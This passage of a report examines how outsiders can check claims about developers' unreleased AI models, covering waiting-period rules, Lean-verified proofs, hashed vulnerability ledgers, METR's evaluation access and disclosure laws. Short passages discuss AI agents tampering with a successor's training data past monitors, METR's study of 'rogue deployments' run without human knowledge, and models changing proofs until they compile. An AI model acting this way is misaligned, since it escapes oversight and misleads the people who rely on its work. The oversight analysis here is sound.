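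Both groups' predictions came partly true. Anthropic and OpenAI released models that help with AI research. But Anthropic restricted how much Fable 5 could help people building rival frontier models, and both companies' staff could use the strongest models months or weeks before anyone else.

### Waiting periods

Since November 2026 the debate has turned to rules that would delay developers' own use of their newest models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. It would mainly require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances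 the frontier, as an experiment.

A waiting period before researchers can use a new model would probably slow AI progress only modestly. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. It attributes the small effect to researchers being able to carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they share its assumptions. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) dismisses the 14-day wait as far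 too short.

Amodei's rule wouldn't require a developer to release anything. Patel wants to let developers use a model to build its successor only after the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton had proposed a similar rule a week earlier, without a fixed period. Patel's version would allow the public model to have extra safeguards, so Anthropic could use Mythos 5 for research once Fable 5 had been available for 90 days.

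Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to help build its successor, because monitors that can't catch a customer making a biological weapon can't be trusted to catch AI agents tampering with the next model's training data. But a developer can choose and watch its own staff, so a model might be safe enough for research but not for sale. Controlling who uses the model doesn't help if the danger comes from the model itself, which is the case Patel worries about most.

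Patel's rule would make it much easier to judge which developer leads. Outsiders would have three months to test each model before its developer could use it to speed up research, so benchmark rankings would cover every model used that way. A developer could still train a better model and keep it secret, but would gain no research advantage from it.

Someone would still have to check which models the developer was actually using for research. Patel would also let public models refuse to help with frontier AI research, so outsiders might be unable to test the skill that matters most in determining who leads next.

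## How can outsiders check claims about a model they cannot use?

No law requires developers to let the public test a model before they use it for research, so outsiders have to judge internal models from whatever information leaves the company. The best evidence is work that anyone can check without trusting the people who produced it. But the developer chooses which work to publish and will usually choose what its model does best.

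### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, that he had made with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

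Some results that come with Lean code are less secure than this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists four questions to ask about such code, especially if an AI model wrote it.

Outsiders also need to check whether the theorem in the code is the one that was announced. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The opposite mistake, a statement that is too weak, could make a hard theorem trivial to prove. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. The Riemann proof is safer in this respect because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's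 code proves that statement.

The code also has to compile, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Buzzard's other two questions are whether the code proves the theorem it states, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one such bug, since fixed, that made Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Checkers run important proofs through several independently written kernels because the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

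Outsiders can check a model's published results without using the model, as an audit of Anthropic's next big result shows. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, and credited it to an internal Claude research model. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof from scratch and ran it through three kernels, which all accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces. A counterexample for the broader class of Banach spaces would not have been new, because mathematicians already had some.

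Outsiders can check a formal proof without understanding it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of OpenAI's formal proofs and checking them this way.

However, a Lean check covers only the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a model translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't match the written one. This is a bigger problem for someone relying on the paper than for someone judging the model, because if the formal statement is right, the model still found a proof, even though it differs from the one in the paper.

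### What a proof leaves out

These proofs are better evidence of capability than a benchmark score, because the model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found. But a finished proof doesn't show the computing power, human help or failed attempts behind it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the project used about six billion output tokens over a little less than two weeks. At Fable 5's list price of $50 per million, that output would cost about $300,000. The internal model was "roughly comparable" to Fable 5.1, which customers could soon use. So this impressive result, a formal version of a known proof, is evidence of a large budget and good tools for coordinating agents, but not of a secret model far ahead of the public one.

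The amount of human help varied even more. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Quanta's *Transformation* adds that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. A proof of a lesser theorem from one prompt may therefore be better evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof.

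Outsiders can't tell who did what from the bylines on the companies' papers. Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while OpenAI lists itself. When Quanta Magazine asked OpenAI about one of its papers, a spokesperson said it was the work of everyone at the company.

Selective reporting is the hardest of these to detect. Suppose one developer tries 1,000 open problems with a model that solves 1% of them, and another tries 100 problems with a model that solves 10%. Each can announce ten new theorems, and outsiders could tell the models apart only if both developers also published their failures.

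Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased Claude model had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but in the attempt had raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the model's techniques to lead to a full proof. A full proof came just over three months later, so a good partial result can be a poor guide to how soon the complete one will follow.

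The announcement date isn't a reliable guide to when a model gained an ability. Alpöge wrote that the timing of his announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. The proof shows that Anthropic had a model capable of this work by 20 November, but the model may have had that ability for some time before that.

Finally, mathematics is an unusual field because a computer can check whether the model has succeeded. A developer could be well ahead in proofs but behind in biology or in managing a long project.

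### Sealed evidence

A developer can't always publish its best results immediately. For example, details of an unrepaired software flaw would help attackers. The developer can instead make a cryptographic commitment, which means publishing a hash of the document that describes the result now and the document itself later. This proves that the developer already had the result when it published the hash. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, and changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different hash.

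*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the model on 7 April, when more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The paper acknowledged that this made some of its claims hard to verify. It published 15 hashes of documents about the flaws and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of Anthropic reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. On 17 July Anthropic's page still showed all 15 hashes without the documents. This was within the deadline, which was 20 August for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement.

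A hash on its own proves very little. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind theirs "could be empty". A hash becomes evidence only once the developer reveals the document and somebody confirms that the flaw it describes is real.

Anthropic has since extended the practice to a public ledger, which had 7,349 hashes by 2 November. Anthropic (2026) also publishes how far its findings have progressed.

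| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, which is strong evidence that Claude finds real flaws in large numbers. That rate may not hold for all 38,000 findings, because Anthropic gives priority to the ones it thinks are most serious. The 6,009 also include flaws that were already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the same check. The number of patches is the hardest figure to dispute, since maintainers have no reason to repair a flaw that doesn't exist, but it lags far behind because repairs take time.

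One of the April claims has held up well. Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By November, the figure was 88% of 1,868 reports. They also estimated in April that, if such agreement held, Anthropic had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. By November, the reviewing firms had rated 189 as critical, but they had reviewed too few findings to confirm or refute the estimate.

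These totals combine Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models, so none of them measures Mythos Preview alone. A hash commitment also can't prove which model found a flaw. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* questioned whether Mythos Preview had found a much-publicised flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The official advisory credited only Nicholas Carlini "using Claude", and Carlini's team had been finding similar flaws with the older Opus 4.6. Carlini confirmed by email that he had used Mythos Preview.

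The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared publicly. An outsider can be sure of a date only if someone independent saved a copy of the hash at the time.

A developer could also abuse commitments by sealing many claims and revealing only the ones that turn out well. Anthropic's rules partly prevent this. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes hashes from the ledger and labels withdrawn entries. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and a date, so they can count the withdrawals without learning what was wrong.

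### Four companies let METR in

Evaluators who can use a model can choose their own questions, unlike outsiders reading a proof or a ledger. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR also saw the models' raw reasoning and private information on how each company used and monitored them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called this access unprecedented.

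METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make it robust against serious attempts to stop it.

The report can't be used to rank the four developers, although METR had all their models. It says METR "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". Ranking them would have been difficult anyway. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary of the full report, says the most capable agents had essentially saturated METR's time horizon tests.

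According to the same summary, METR found none of the shared models significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models of 19 May. If the summary is accurate, none of the four companies had shown METR a model that was still far ahead of publicly known models two months later.

That is good evidence against a huge hidden lead in early 2026, but it has limits. "Publicly documented" includes Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use, so the finding is compatible with a large gap between internal and public models. A model could also have been well ahead in March and lost its lead by May. The finding also depends on the companies' honesty, because they themselves confirmed that they had shared their best models.

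The conditions of access also gave the companies a lot of control. If a company left the pilot before approving the release of its private information, METR would not tell the public, so a report with four participants might have begun with five. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information, and METR noted this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

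METR says it accepted such terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Still, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Anthropic had more control over METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research speed, and redacted it heavily.

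METR published its report nine weeks after the four-week assessment period ended. The frontier usually moves about two and a half points on Epoch's index in that time, so an assessment like this can describe where developers stood but will rarely show who leads on the day it comes out. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

### Reports that developers write about themselves

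System cards and risk reports often contain more detail on a model than any outside assessment. But readers can't repeat the tests on a withheld model, so Meta was able to publish impressive scores for Llama 4 Behemoth even though the model was disappointing.

Statements that work against a company's interests deserve more trust. Anthropic gained nothing obvious by disclosing that its Fermat project used a model no better than Fable 5.1. A system card can also help outsiders reconstruct a past gap between internal and public models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which says that staff used several early versions of the model during its training. By the time readers learn this, though, they can usually test the model themselves.

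### Insiders and executives

Anonymous employees' accounts are harder to check than a system card, but they can reveal what a developer would prefer to hide. A proof, a ledger or an invited evaluation exists only because the developer agreed to it. Anonymous accounts are therefore most useful for learning that a model exists or that a project has failed, as OpenAI's Arrakis did, and least useful for measuring how good a model is. An account is more credible if it includes a detail that later events could contradict, such as a release date or a test score. Mills' sources described the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI only as "far more powerful", which is too vague to test in this way.

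Executives risk their reputations when they make public claims, but they are also selling something. Their claims often sound precise but are hard to test. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes a March 2025 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* cites his later statement that AI was generating about 90% of Anthropic's own code. He hadn't specified whose code the forecast covered, so the later figure doesn't show that it came true. The share of code a model writes is also a poor measure of how difficult that code is.

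Sam Altman set OpenAI a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. There is no agreed test for what counts as an intern, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the first goal. Such goals are better evidence of what a company is trying to build than of what it has.

### What the law makes developers disclose

All the evidence so far depends on someone at the company choosing to share it. Two laws also require some disclosure about internal models, though neither was written to show which developer leads.

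California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, send the state a summary of these assessments every quarter, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who report problems. But the summaries are confidential, and they contain conclusions about risk rather than the underlying test results.

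Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, and in some cases to systems whose output people use in the EU. But it exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. A model that helps build its successor might count as scientific research or as an ordinary business tool.

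Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers should describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that this detailed report is due only when they put the model on the market. For a model that never leaves the company, the main document is a general safety framework.

The same paper, which describes the rules as of January 2026, identifies three gaps in them:

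- **Scope.** SB 53 uses trigger terms such as "extensively" without defining them, and no register lists the developers it covers. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, does require developers to register, but not their internal models.
- **Timing.** The rules assume that a model changes at distinct moments, such as a release, whereas developers can keep altering an internal model. SB 53 doesn't say which changes require a new disclosure between quarterly summaries. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for only six weeks before its announcement, so a quarterly summary could have arrived after the news.
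- **Information.** Regulators depend on developers to tell them which internal models exist and what they can do. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for independent verification.

Scope may be the easiest problem to fix. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than a public or commercial release. Regulators may therefore be able to cover internal models without new legislation, although a clear definition would be safer.

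Getting useful information is harder. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should reveal about a model's abilities. They propose that developers explain how each internal model relates to their public ones, where its abilities differ sharply, and what share of internal computing power it uses. Developers would also report each model's scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

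If several developers published scores on the same benchmarks, outsiders could roughly compare their internal models for the first time. They would still need an auditor with the right to see every model and rerun the tests, to confirm that each company had tested its best model under similar conditions.
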